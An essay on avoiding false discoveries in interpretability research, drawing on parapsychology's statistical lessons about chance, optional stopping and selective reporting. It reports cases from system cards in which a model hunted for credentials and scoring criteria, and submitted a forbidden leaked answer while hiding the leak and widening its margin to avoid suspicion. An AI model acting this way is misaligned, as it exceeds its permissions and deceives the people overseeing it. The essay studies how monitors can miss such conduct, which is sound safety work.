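# Protecting interpretability research from apophenia with the methods parapsychology learned to use

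## Features, circuits and apophenia

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that studies the inner workings of neural networks to explain how they produce their outputs. Developers design the training process but not the mechanisms a network learns from it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases developers do not understand these mechanisms. Researchers report two main kinds of finding: features, which are properties of the input that a network represents, and circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out a computation.

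Researchers can measure an enormous number of things in a large network, and people find meaning easily. A researcher may therefore see a convincing feature or circuit in a pattern that comes from chance, the choice of data or the researcher's own expectations. Psychiatrists use the word apophenia for seeing connections that are not there. Parapsychologists, who study alleged psychic effects such as telepathy, have struggled with the same problem for more than a century and have adopted many defences against it.

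### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a list of numbers. The network updates these lists layer by layer and uses the last one to compute a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. The numbers it produces along the way for a given text are called activations. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer adds its results to a running list called the residual stream, which holds 512 numbers per token in the small open model Pythia-70M. The layers contain neurons, which each output one number, and attention heads, which move information between positions in the text.

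Early researchers often looked for features in single neurons, but they kept finding neurons and attention heads that respond to several unrelated things. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that a network learns more features than it has dimensions and stores each one as a direction, meaning a particular weighted mixture of the network's activations. The directions overlap a little, which does little harm as long as only a few features are active at once. If that is right, researchers should be looking for directions, and even a 512-dimensional space contains infinitely many.

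Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways to search. One begins with a concept and looks for the part of the network that corresponds to it, often with a probe, which is a simple classifier or a direction that researchers fit to activations to detect the concept. The AI company Anthropic, for example, wanted to measure whether its model Claude Mythos 5 registers that it is being tested. For one of its probes, it took the activations for a sentence about an AI in a simulated test, subtracted those for a matching sentence about an ordinary conversation, and used the difference as the direction to measure along. A probe that works shows that the activations contain the information, but it doesn't show whether the network uses it. The other way begins with the network's parts and tries to work out what each one does.

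### How researchers label a latent

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers train to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and their version is short enough to write out. For an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, the SAE computes

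$$\mathbf{c} = \mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = M^{T}\mathbf{c} = \sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

The rows $\mathbf{f}_i$ of the matrix $M$ are the directions in the dictionary. The coefficients $c_i$ give the amount of each one in $\mathbf{x}$, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training adjusts $M$ and $\mathbf{b}$ to minimise

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|\mathbf{c}\|_1$$

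The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. Cunningham and colleagues call the entries "dictionary features", but the loss rewards only accurate, sparse reconstruction. Researchers still have to establish that a given latent corresponds to a concept people can name.

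To label a latent, a researcher collects the passages on which it is most active, reads them and writes a label. When there are thousands of latents, a language model does this instead. In the procedure that Cunningham and colleagues adopted from OpenAI, a language model reads some text on which the latent is active and writes a description. From a second prompt containing only that description, a language model then predicts how active the latent will be on other text. The auto-interpretability score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

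Cunningham and colleagues printed the results for the first five latents in one dictionary, where the order is arbitrary. The descriptions all sound reasonable, and their wording gives no hint of how differently they scored. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means that the predicted activations were slightly negatively correlated with the real ones. On average, the latents scored well above random directions and other standard ways of dividing up the activations, although the advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last.

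Predicting when a latent is active doesn't establish what it does. Researchers test its effect by ablation, which removes the latent's contribution, or by steering, which adds the latent's direction to the activations while the model writes. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that is active mostly on apostrophes. When they ablated it, the logit for an "s" immediately after the apostrophe, as in "let's", fell the most. This effect fits the latent's activity well, but "apostrophes" would be too broad a label because other latents respond to the apostrophes in "don't" and "we'll". They had also searched for clear cases, so the example doesn't show how common such clear latents are.

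Steering sometimes produces the opposite of what a label suggests. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing, describes a session in which the model searched a computer's memory for credentials it lacked. A latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Turning the latent down reduced this searching because the model approached the task by ordinary means. Turning it up also reduced the searching, because the model more often called the task unsafe and refused. Anthropic interprets the latent as encoding both the content of a transgression and a negative connotation. This may well be right, but Anthropic reached the interpretation after seeing the result, and an increase in searching would have seemed to confirm the label just as well.

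### How researchers arrive at a circuit

Researchers studying a circuit start from a behaviour. In one much-studied case, the model has to complete "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" with "Bob". The researchers then look for the components responsible, either by ablation or by activation patching, which replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from another.

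Cunningham and colleagues ran a model on a sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and saved the coefficients of the latents at one layer, $\bar{c}_j$. They ran it again on the original sentence and, for a chosen set $F$ of latents, swapped the saved values in:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{c}_j - c_j)\,\mathbf{f}_j$$

If the output moves towards "Vanessa", the latents in $F$ matter for the choice of name. An automated search over 50 such sentences ranked the latents by how far patching each one moved the output in the intended direction. Patching a few latents brought the output as close to the "Vanessa" run as patching a larger number of principal components, a conventional statistical way to split up the same activations.

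This procedure yields a list of parts that matter. To get from the list to a circuit, researchers trace how the parts feed one another and interpret the result as an algorithm: one head detects the repeated name, another suppresses it, and a third copies the remaining name. The measurements constrain this interpretation less than they constrain the list, and human intuition is an unreliable guide to what they leave open. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. It used a Fourier transform, a way of turning numbers into waves, where a person would add and carry, and researchers understood the strategy only in retrospect.

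### Apophenia

The German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined the word "apophenia" (*Apophänie*) in a 1958 book on the beginnings of schizophrenia. He meant an "unmotivated seeing of connections" together with a specific feeling of abnormal meaningfulness. In his account, as *Do delusions have and give meaning?* summarises it, patients first go through a phase of suspense, like an actor's tension before going on stage, in which they feel that something is about to happen but cannot tell what. The delusional meaning then comes as a revelation, an "aha" that relieves the dread.

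Later writers extended the term to errors that healthy people often make, such as the gambler's belief that a run of red makes black more likely. For research, it is useful to define it slightly more broadly, as seeing a meaningful pattern where there is none or attributing a real pattern to the wrong source. Conrad's observation about the "aha" also applies to a researcher who spends an afternoon studying a latent's examples and suddenly sees what they have in common, because the feeling is the same whether the label is true or false.

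### Three errors about one latent

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE with 100,000 latents and collects ten pairs of transcripts. In each pair, a language model deceives a user in one transcript and is honest in the other. One latent is more active in the deceptive transcript of every pair. Elsewhere, the texts that activate it most strongly include a con man's patter and a forged letter, and the researcher labels it "deception".

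This could be luck. If a latent unrelated to deception has an even chance of being more active on the deceptive side of any pair, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being more active on that side in all ten pairs. Among 100,000 such latents, about 98 would meet that standard by chance. The con man and the forged letter are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researcher read the examples with deception already in mind. If the result was luck, testing the latent on new pairs would probably reveal it.

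The pattern may also be real but have a different source from the one the researcher assumed. Perhaps the researcher obtained the deceptive transcripts by asking the model to play a swindler, and the latent responds to role-play, or to words like "secretly". It would then pass a test on a thousand new pairs made in the same way. Transcripts of a different sort would expose the mistake, such as one where a swindler tells the truth, or one with a lie but no role-play. Anthropic ran into this problem when it used latents to monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview. It had to discard groups of transcripts in which a latent was active only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.

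Suppose the researcher has ruled out both luck and role-play. The latent is active whenever the model tells a user something false that it could have got right, and steering with it makes such statements more frequent. "Deception" fits these results, but so does "telling users what they want to hear" if every lie in the tests was welcome to the user. Distinguishing between the two labels would require a test with unwelcome lies or welcome truths. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. Even if the data are flawless, it is a mistake to report one surviving explanation as though it were the only one.

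*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper named after a brain-scan study of a dead fish, divides the failures along similar lines. It distinguishes errors of estimation (such as failing to correct for chance results), mismatches between the quantity measured and the claim, and non-identifiability. It adds a fourth failure, in which even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly. These problems occur in current research. The paper cites reports that SAEs, probes and circuit searches can return plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

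### When a label bears on safety

Developers now use such evidence to help judge whether a model is safe. During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic picked out latents for a list of worrying concepts, such as deception, and flagged any sampled transcript on which a latent's peak activity reached the top one per cent of a reference set. It then sorted the flagged transcripts and had people read the most worrying. In one of them, a latent labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria it would be scored on, which it eventually found. The reviewers could see the search in the transcript, so they hardly needed the label to be right.

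In another episode, Anthropic relied much more heavily on the labels. The model had been told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it ran a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted the leaked number without disclosing the leak, and widened its margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic judged the search accidental because no worrying latents were active when the model wrote it.

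Latents with labels about cheating did become active once the answer had appeared, so the dictionary could evidently represent something related to cheating. Still, inactive latents are evidence that a model isn't cheating only if the labels are right and the dictionary is complete enough. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that it had tried and failed to use SAEs to detect when Claude Mythos 5 was taking a grader into account, although other methods suggested that the model often did so. Anthropic suspected that the relevant latents were missing or that its procedure for interpreting them was inadequate. Such a miss is more serious than a false alarm, which wastes an afternoon of some reviewers' time, because a "deception" latent that tracks something else could help a deceptive model pass its safety assessment.

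Comparing several instruments may not show what each one measures. For the same system card, Anthropic measured whether the model recognised tests using probes, descriptions of its activations written by another model, and follow-up questions. All three measures rose when the test scenarios were more suspicious, which suggests that they track something real. But they correlated only weakly, and Anthropic could not tell whether they captured different aspects of recognising a test or were noisy or flawed.

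Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 relies on written descriptions of this kind. According to one, the model "never actually ran" a test whose result it had reported. The transcript supports this, since the model had no tools for running code. Another finding was that the model had settled on a harmful action before it began to reason about whether to take it. That finding is much harder to check from outside, and it is the sort that would matter most.

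### Why study parapsychology

Parapsychologists study psi, their name for telepathy, precognition (knowledge of future events) and other alleged psychic effects. Organised research began with the founding of the Society for Psychical Research in London in 1882. In the 1930s J. B. Rhine made psi a laboratory subject at Duke University, where volunteers guessed the symbols on hidden cards over thousands of trials and Rhine compared their hits with the number expected by chance. Critics replied that volunteers could have glimpsed the cards, scorers could have made mistakes and researchers could have chosen which results to publish. Over the following decades parapsychologists responded by tightening their methods. They kept judges ignorant of the right answers, registered their plans before collecting data, ran sham experiments and carried out joint studies with sceptics.

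*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that interpretability researchers build guardrails, and points to the reforms psychologists made after many of their published findings failed to replicate. Parapsychologists had adopted some of those reforms earlier, under heavier suspicion, and their experience is useful whether or not psi exists. If psi does not exist, every positive result in the field came from chance, error or fraud. The literature then shows how much apparent evidence intelligent people can gather for something that isn't real, and what happened to that evidence as safeguards improved. If psi does exist, parapsychologists needed the same safeguards to distinguish a small real effect from results with ordinary causes. A researcher with a latent labelled "deception" likewise has to rule out other explanations for the evidence behind that label.

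## How parapsychology kept finding positive results

### What a card score is worth

Rhine's packs held 25 cards, five for each of five symbols: a star, a plus sign, waves, a rectangle and a circle. A subject who guesses blindly has a one in five chance on every card and can expect 5 hits in a run through the pack, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{25 \times \tfrac{1}{5} \times \tfrac{4}{5}} = 2$ hits. One good run is therefore weak evidence of ability, since someone with none will score 7 or more in 22 per cent of runs.

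Luck evens out over a long series, so the same average becomes much harder to reach by luck. If a subject averages $h$ hits above 5 over $n$ runs, the total lies

$$z = \frac{hn}{2\sqrt{n}} = \frac{h\sqrt{n}}{2}$$

standard deviations above expectation. An average of 7 gives $z = 2$ after four runs, and luck would do at least that well about once in 30 attempts. After 25 runs the same average gives $z = 5$, which luck would match about once in a million attempts. Statisticians call this probability the p-value, and psychologists by convention call a result significant when p is below 0.05, or one in twenty.

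Rhine (1937), in *Some Basic Experiments in Extra-sensory Perception*, illustrated his scoring with 90 hits in 300 trials, where chance predicts 60. He put the odds against luck at 50,000 to 1, which is about right. His star subject, Hubert Pearce, had far stronger results. Pearce averaged 9.5 hits over 66 runs with packs he had never seen. In another series, he sat in the university library while an assistant turned the cards in a different building at least 100 yards away. He averaged 7.5 hits over 74 runs. *Extrasensory Perception*, a later review of the field, puts the probability of that score by chance at less than $10^{-22}$.

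Luck did not produce those scores. Rhine argued that he had also excluded sensory cues, so only extrasensory perception remained, but the calculation rules out only luck. A subject who identified the cards from their backs could get the same scores. Diaconis (1978), a statistician and professional magician, made this point in *Statistical Problems in ESP Research*, arguing that nobody seriously believes the simple chance model in a badly controlled experiment, so there is little interest in rejecting it.

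A long series of trials also makes very small flaws statistically significant. Suppose a subject glimpses one card in every hundred and guesses the rest. Each glimpse turns a one in five chance into a certainty, which adds 0.8 of a hit. That averages 0.2 extra hits per run of 25 cards, and nobody watching would notice a subject who averaged 5.2 instead of 5. But Rhine's laboratory had reported well over 100,000 trials by 1936. Over 100,000 trials, this subject would reach $z = 6.3$, with odds of more than a billion to one against luck.

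Sometimes researchers compare results with the wrong chance score. Diaconis (1981) describes a person who guessed the colours of 20 cards, learned the answer after each guess and got 14 right. A guesser who keeps count of the colours already turned up can expect 12.3 hits without any psychic ability, but 14 looks almost significant (p = 0.058) if the expected score is taken to be 10. A radio experiment by the Zenith company had a similar problem. Listeners posted in their guesses at a random sequence, and the analysis treated every listener's guesses as random too. People who try to invent random sequences tend to invent similar ones, so many listeners score well together when the target resembles a popular sequence.

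### Stopping at a good moment

The p-value also assumes that the experimenter decided in advance how much data to collect. This is easy to neglect in card guessing, because a series has no natural length and there are always reasons to do a few more runs or let a tired subject go home.

Suppose an experimenter plans a series on someone with no ability, tests for significance halfway through and stops if the result is significant. Otherwise the experimenter finishes the series and tests everything. Write $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ for the standardised scores from the two halves, and count a surprising result in either direction. The chance of a false positive is then

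$$P(|Z_1| > 1.96) + P\left(|Z_1| \le 1.96 \ \text{and}\ \frac{|Z_1 + Z_2|}{\sqrt{2}} > 1.96\right) \approx 0.050 + 0.033 = 0.083$$

One extra look at the data raises the error rate from 5 per cent to over 8. Ten evenly spaced looks raise it to 19 per cent, and twenty to 25 per cent. An experimenter who can keep collecting data indefinitely is certain to get a significant result eventually, because the running total will at some point drift past any fixed number of standard deviations.

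Many researchers thought it harmless to decide when to stop an experiment by looking at interim results. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) cites a survey in which about 70 per cent of behavioural scientists admitted to doing this. In the paper's simulations, a researcher who began with 10 people in each of two groups and tested again after adding one to each, up to 50 per group, found a non-existent effect 22 per cent of the time. Parapsychologists knew of the danger well before 2011. *A Meta-Analysis of Forced-Choice Precognition Experiments* (Honorton and Ferrari, 1989) combined half a century of guessing experiments and included only studies of fixed length.

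### Choosing what counts as a success

In 1972 Diaconis watched a young man he calls B.D. perform at Harvard. Onlookers shuffled a red pack and a blue pack and named two cards, the ace of spades and the three of hearts. They turned up cards from both packs together until one of the named cards appeared. This was the three of hearts from the red pack. B.D. shouted "Fourteen", and the fourteenth card further down the blue pack was that pack's three of hearts.

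The odds against that exact event are long, but B.D. had never said what he was going to do. The audience would have been just as amazed if the two threes had turned up together, or the two aces, or an ace beside a three. They would have accepted the ace of spades as the fourteenth card, or either card as the fifteenth. Diaconis added up the possibilities he could think of and found that the chance of a success of this kind was better than one in eight. When B.D. missed outright, the audience mostly sympathised. Diaconis also saw him use sleight of hand on other tricks.

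Researchers can do much the same thing when they choose among analyses after seeing the data. Simmons and colleagues simulated four common choices. They drew random numbers for two groups of 20 with no real difference between them and counted how often at least one permitted analysis came out significant.

| What the researcher may do | False positives at p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Run one planned test | 5% |
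| Use either of two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or the trend across all three | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Together, the four choices produce false positives much more often than the roughly 36 per cent expected if their separate chances of error simply added up. The rate is higher because the choices can be combined. Three outcomes, three ways to handle gender, four ways to compare conditions and two sample sizes make 72 possible analyses. A researcher can benefit from this flexibility without running all 72, by trying a few, stopping at one that gives a positive result and finding good reasons for it afterwards.

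Simmons and colleagues then did this with real people. They reported that students who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, than students who heard a different song (p = 0.040). Everything they reported was true, but they left out a third song, about a dozen other questions, and that they had checked the results after roughly every ten participants. The effect also depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, p was 0.33.

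A researcher with a promising latent must make similar choices about which layer and dictionary to use, whether to measure peak or average activity, and which odd transcripts to leave out. Each of these choices can be reasonable. Simmons and colleagues stress that the problem is ambiguity, because a person who wants a result and has several defensible options will tend to judge the one that favors that result as the most defensible.

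### Failures that stay in the drawer

Rhine wrote that his 1937 article described selected experiments in which "both good conditions prevailed and good scores resulted". He thought this was fair because he had left out no trials within any series, but choosing whole series by their scores also biases the record. This is an example of what psychologists call the file drawer problem, in which failed studies stay in a drawer unpublished.

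The file drawer does more than hide failures. It also gives an effect that doesn't exist a definite and believable size. Researchers often express an effect as $d$, the average departure from chance divided by the standard deviation between participants. Suppose many laboratories test 100 people each for a non-existent ability and publish only if the result is significant in the predicted direction, which requires $z > 1.645$. The published studies will then have an average $z$ of

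$$\frac{\varphi(1.645)}{0.05} \approx 2.06$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the normal curve. Dividing by $\sqrt{100}$ gives an average $d$ of 0.21. Anyone who read only the journals would see one experiment after another agree on a small, steady effect. For each published success, though, 19 failures would have to go unpublished, so an extreme result such as Pearce's is out of reach. No university is big enough to hold $10^{22}$ failed series.

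In 1976 the parapsychologists' professional association adopted a policy of encouraging researchers to submit and publish studies whatever the outcome, as Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues (2016) note in *Feeling the future*. How much bias remained is disputed. Pooley (2024), in *Optimising methodological practices within psychology*, describes a simulation by Bierman and colleagues of ganzfeld telepathy experiments, in which chance alone gives a 25 per cent hit rate. The simulated researchers used questionable practices at the rates found in mainstream psychology. Publication bias added 3.5 percentage points to the hit rate, relabelling failed confirmatory studies as pilots added 2.8, and optional stopping added 0.9.

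Bierman and colleagues concluded that such practices could explain about 60 per cent of the reported effect, and that the rest was still statistically significant (p = 0.003). Other parapsychologists objected. John Palmer complained that the simulation assumed misconduct without examining any individual experiment, and Peter Bancel found that even universal use of these practices fitted the real results poorly. The simulation can't establish what ganzfeld researchers did, but it makes it hard to rule out that practices ordinary in psychology at the time helped produce a hit rate a few points above chance.

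### When misses become evidence

Parapsychologists also interpreted some failures as successes. Psi-missing is the idea that a subject who scores reliably below chance is using psi to avoid the target. Displacement is the idea that a subject perceives the wrong card, perhaps the next one or the one after that. A decline effect is a fall in scores during a session, a career or a whole line of research. Some parapsychologists regard this decline as a property of psi.

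Any of these could be true of a real ability, but each adds another way to get a positive result by chance. Counting significant misses as well as significant hits doubles a 5 per cent error rate to 10 per cent. Checking each guess against the target, the two cards before it and the two after it gives five comparisons. If misses count too, the probability that at least one comparison will look significant by chance is about $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41 per cent.

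Declines can easily appear without psi. Among 100 volunteers with no ability, about two will get 10 or more hits in their first run. If a researcher keeps those two for further study, each will average 5 hits in the next run, and it will look as though boredom or pressure has weakened their ability. Evidence of a decline across whole literatures also depends on which studies are included. Pooley reports that one analysis of 108 ganzfeld studies found effects shrinking over 34 years, but the trend was no longer significant without the outliers, and a reanalysis of the more recent studies found no decline.

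Still, rescuing a hypothesis after a failure can be legitimate. In a famous card experiment by the British researcher S. G. Soal, the first analysis found nothing. Several years later, the experimenters noticed that a subject seemed to be naming the card two places ahead. They stated this as a hypothesis and checked it against the old data and then against new data, and the pattern held. Diaconis says that almost everyone accepts this procedure, because the new data could have refuted the hypothesis. But the procedure doesn't protect against unreliable records. Diaconis adds that critics have called the experiment's records unreliable, and Honorton and Ferrari excluded Soal's work from their review for that reason.

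Honorton and Ferrari accepted a study of displacement only if the report also gave the number of direct hits, so that an experimenter could not drop the original measure once another looked better.

*As it occurred to me* (Roe, 2016) describes a series of experiments built around a greyhound-racing game. The first three studies found little overall evidence of psi, but Roe thought there were "enough secondary effects" to suggest more than noise. His team speculated that the assistant who ran the sessions might be the problem, so Roe ran half the sessions of a fourth study himself. His participants did significantly better in some conditions. The team had tested the idea in a new experiment, and the experimenters had rated their confidence in each participant before they knew the score. But success in some conditions still leaves room to choose which results to count, and Roe describes later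 findings on experimenter effects as equivocal.

Rabeyron (2020) takes this reasoning to its logical conclusion in *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False*. If psi exists, the experimenter and the first person to analyse the data may both influence the result through it. Rabeyron also suggests that psi may fade when someone repeats an experiment. He rightly concludes that no conventional experiment could then establish where an effect came from. If success, failure and reversal are all compatible with psi, none of them is much evidence for it.

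Interpretability researchers can similarly explain a failure by saying that "the feature is split" across several latents or "the feature is distributed" across many directions. Both explanations can be true. For example, the apostrophe latent that Cunningham and colleagues found is one of several that split the feature, but the split is specific and anyone can check it on new text.

Without such a check, a researcher can defend almost any label by appealing to splitting. In the earlier example of a dictionary of 100,000 latents and ten pairs of transcripts, suppose the "deception" latent is more active on the deceptive side in only six pairs. The researcher decides that a second latent must cover the other four. An unrelated latent has a 1 in 16 chance of being more active on the deceptive side in all four, so about 6,250 latents would qualify by luck. Support for the claim that a feature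 is distributed is even easier to find. If each of the 20 transcripts supplies one list of 512 activations, some direction will, barring exact coincidences, separate the two groups perfectly however the researcher labels the transcripts.

Either explanation is scientifically acceptable once the researcher names the latents or fixes the direction, predicts which new transcripts will activate them and says what result would count as a failure. Researchers can also use ablation, a test Rhine never had. If two latents jointly produce a behaviour, removing both should impair it more than removing either one. Without such tests, a researcher can explain away a failed label by calling the concept "distributed", much as parapsychologists explained away low scores as psi-missing.

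### Bem's nine experiments

A leading psychology journal published *Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011), which reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Daryl Bem, a well-known social psychologist at Cornell, wanted a simple demonstration that any competent experimenter could repeat, "including a skeptical one", according to the Society for Psychical Research's *Feeling the Future Precognition Experiments*. So he took familiar psychological effects and reversed the order of events. In two experiments, for example, students took a memory test and then practised some of the words, to see whether the later practice had improved their scores.

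In Experiment 1, 100 students saw two curtains on a screen and chose the one they felt had a picture behind it. The computer selected the picture and its position only after they chose. Students found the erotic pictures 53.1 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance (p = 0.01, $d$ = 0.25), which is about 48 extra hits in 1,560 trials. They found the other pictures 49.8 per cent of the time. To check the software, Bem also replaced the students with random number generators and found no effect.

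Eight of the nine experiments reached significance, and the average $d$ was 0.22. If psi doesn't exist and each experiment had the nominal 5 per cent false-positive rate, the chance of eight or more successes would be about one in three billion. At 60.7 per cent, the highest rate in the simulations by Simmons and colleagues, it would be about one in thirteen. Those simulations modelled a different design, so they don't tell us Bem's true rate. But the comparison shows how much his case depends on what happened before the final analysis.

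Bem was open about some of this. He reported that he had done extensive pilot testing, tried several personality measures that predicted nothing, and left out one small experiment with chance results. He often reported several analyses to show that they agreed. The article also shows that the 100 sessions of Experiment 1 used two different mixtures of pictures, and that the procedure of Experiment 2 changed after the first 100 sessions. Bem stated that the main hypothesis in Experiment 1 concerned the erotic pictures. He may well have decided this beforehand, but readers have no dated record to check.

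Bem's experiments on boredom give an example of an auxiliary hypothesis. Repeated exposure can make an unpleasant picture less unpleasant, and Bem was testing whether future exposure could too. Students chose between two similar pictures, and the computer then picked one of them at random and flashed it several times. Bem included pairs of neutral pictures only as a control. In sessions with ten exposures, students chose the later-flashed neutral picture only 46.8 per cent of the time. Bem called this a "serendipitous finding" and interpreted it as boredom working backwards in time. Commendably, he then tested the idea on 200 new students in Experiment 7. The score was 49.1 per cent, which was not significant. He blamed this on having shown the pictures for long enough to be consciously seen, and pointed to a significant effect among students who were easily bored. He had predicted that subgroup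 effect, but he explained the failure of the main prediction only after seeing the result.

One group of critics argued that a Bayesian analysis, which weighs the data against how plausible a claim was beforehand, did not support psi. Others thought that eight successes in nine experiments were too many even for a real effect, given the sample sizes, and suspected unreported failures. This second argument works only if the true chance of success was well below what Bem had planned for. He had planned for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a typical psi effect, and at that rate eight or more successes would occur 44 per cent of the time.

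### Ninety experiments and a shared bias

Bem had offered his software to anyone who wanted to repeat the work. In 2016 he and his colleagues published a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of studies) of 90 experiments from 33 laboratories in 14 countries, with 12,406 participants. The combined effect was 0.09 on a scale very similar to $d$, more than six standard deviations from zero. The 69 attempted replications, which exclude Bem's own experiments, averaged 0.06, which was still highly significant.

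Proponents see this as the answer to the critics. Many teams found the effect, and 31 of the replications used Bem's software and procedure unchanged, which limited the experimenters' freedom to improvise. Bem and colleagues argue that this gave many of the benefits of preregistration. They calculated that it would take 544 missing studies with almost no effect to reduce the average effect to a trivial 0.01, and eight of their nine checks for bias supported their conclusion.

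However, only 17 of the 90 experiments were individually significant, which is more than the four or five expected by luck but far fewer than a robust effect would produce. The ninth check tests whether smaller studies report larger effects, as they tend to when small unsuccessful studies go unpublished, and estimates what an extremely large study would find. The estimate was 0.01, with a margin of error that included zero. Another technique, which uses only the significant results, estimated the true effect at 0.20. This is hard to believe, because with an average of 138 participants, an effect of 0.20 should have made about two in three experiments significant. That figure is only a rough guide because sample sizes varied so much.

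Bem's predictions about which experiments would replicate best also failed. In 2011 he expected the priming and recall experiments to be the easiest to replicate and those with erotic or negative pictures to be harder. In the pooled data, the erotic pictures had the largest effect size, at 0.14, and recall had one of the smallest, at 0.04. After seeing the data, Bem and colleagues divided the experiments into "fast-thinking" and "slow-thinking" kinds and proposed that conscious strategies interfere with psi. New experiments could test this idea, but using it to explain the old ones treats a failed prediction as a discovery about how psi works.

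The deeper problem is that pooling removes only errors that differ from study to study. Write the result of study $i$ as

$$y_i = \theta + b + e_i$$

where $\theta$ is the true effect, $b$ is a bias that the studies share and $e_i$ is luck. Averaging over more and more studies makes the luck cancel, and the result settles on $\theta + b$. If psi doesn't exist, it settles on $b$, with a smaller margin of error every time another laboratory joins in. The bias need not be equal in every study so long as it usually points the same way, as it will if researchers everywhere prefer to report successes.

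The bias would not have to be large, either. Judging by Experiment 1, an effect of 0.09 corresponds to roughly one extra hit in 90 trials. The figure of 544 missing studies does little to rule out such a bias, because it takes the 90 included results at face value and accounts only for missing ones. If researchers stopped collecting data at convenient moments or chose among analyses, the bias is in the included studies themselves.

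Bayesian statistics alone cannot distinguish psi from a shared bias. Bem and colleagues calculated that the data were about five billion times more probable if there was some effect than if there was none. By their reckoning, even this would not persuade critics who had started with odds of $10^{20}$ to 1 against psi. But the calculation compares an effect with no effect, and a shared bias looks like an effect. If bias and psi predict the same excess of hits, the data don't change the odds between them. A sceptic who thinks bias is common and psi almost impossible can therefore accept every number in the meta-analysis and reasonably conclude that it measured bias.

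A study designed to prevent the suspected bias could shift those odds. Replication Index's *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (2018), a critic's case against Bem's paper, later added the result of one such study. Believers and sceptics ran it together under strict controls and found no effect. They thought the earlier positive total was probably due to "recognized methodological biases".

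## False discoveries from searching many measurements

Rhine could test only as many people as would take part in his experiments, but a researcher can compare every latent in a sparse autoencoder with a concept in a few minutes. Some latents will match the concept by chance. Brain-imaging researchers and geneticists faced this problem earlier, when their machines began to take thousands of measurements at once.

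### One concept and 65,536 latents

Suppose a dictionary has 65,536 latents and none of them has anything to do with deception. A researcher tests each one on some deceptive and honest transcripts and counts any result with p < 0.05 as a hit. The expected number of hits is

$$65{,}536 \times 0.05 \approx 3{,}277$$

Anyone who reads through the strongest examples of 3,277 latents with deception in mind will find several that look convincing.

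The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes $0.05 / 65{,}536 \approx 7.6 \times 10^{-7}$. It works because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. If each of $m$ tests has a false-positive rate of $\alpha/m$, then

$$P(\text{at least one false positive}) \le m \times \frac{\alpha}{m} = \alpha$$

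This holds however strongly the latents are correlated with one another. Statisticians call the probability on the left the family-wise error rate.

Ten pairs out of ten, as in the earlier example, no longer meets the new threshold. A latent with a perfect record would need 21 pairs to pass, because the chance of 20 out of 20 is $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$, slightly above the threshold. The family of tests also includes every search the researcher made. Someone who looks for 50 concepts and reports the best match has run nearly 3.3 million tests, so the threshold should be about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$.

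### A dead salmon in a scanner

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of the brain, called voxels, while a person does a task. Researchers usually test each voxel separately to see whether its signal changes with the task. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so even at p < 0.001, about 130 would pass by luck.

Bennett, Baird and colleagues showed in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* that testing many voxels without correction can produce false positives. They scanned a dead salmon while showing it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asking it what emotion each person was feeling. At p < 0.001, they found a cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column. When they corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even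 when they allowed a 25 per cent error rate.

The correction was available in every major software package, but many researchers did not use it. In 2008, 26 per cent of the relevant papers in the journal *NeuroImage* reported uncorrected results, as did 33 of 42 presenters at one conference poster session. Some researchers corrected certain comparisons and not others, depending on how the results came out. Many relied on a strict-looking p-value threshold and a minimum cluster size. Bennett and colleagues cite a simulation in which one such rule, p < 0.005 and at least ten adjoining voxels, found clusters in pure noise almost every time.

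They suspected that researchers didn't want to lose results. The researchers' worry was partly reasonable, because the Bonferroni correction can be much too strict for brain scans. Neighbouring voxels have similar signals, so testing 130,000 voxels gives far fewer than 130,000 independent chances of a false positive. The correction therefore discards real effects along with false ones.

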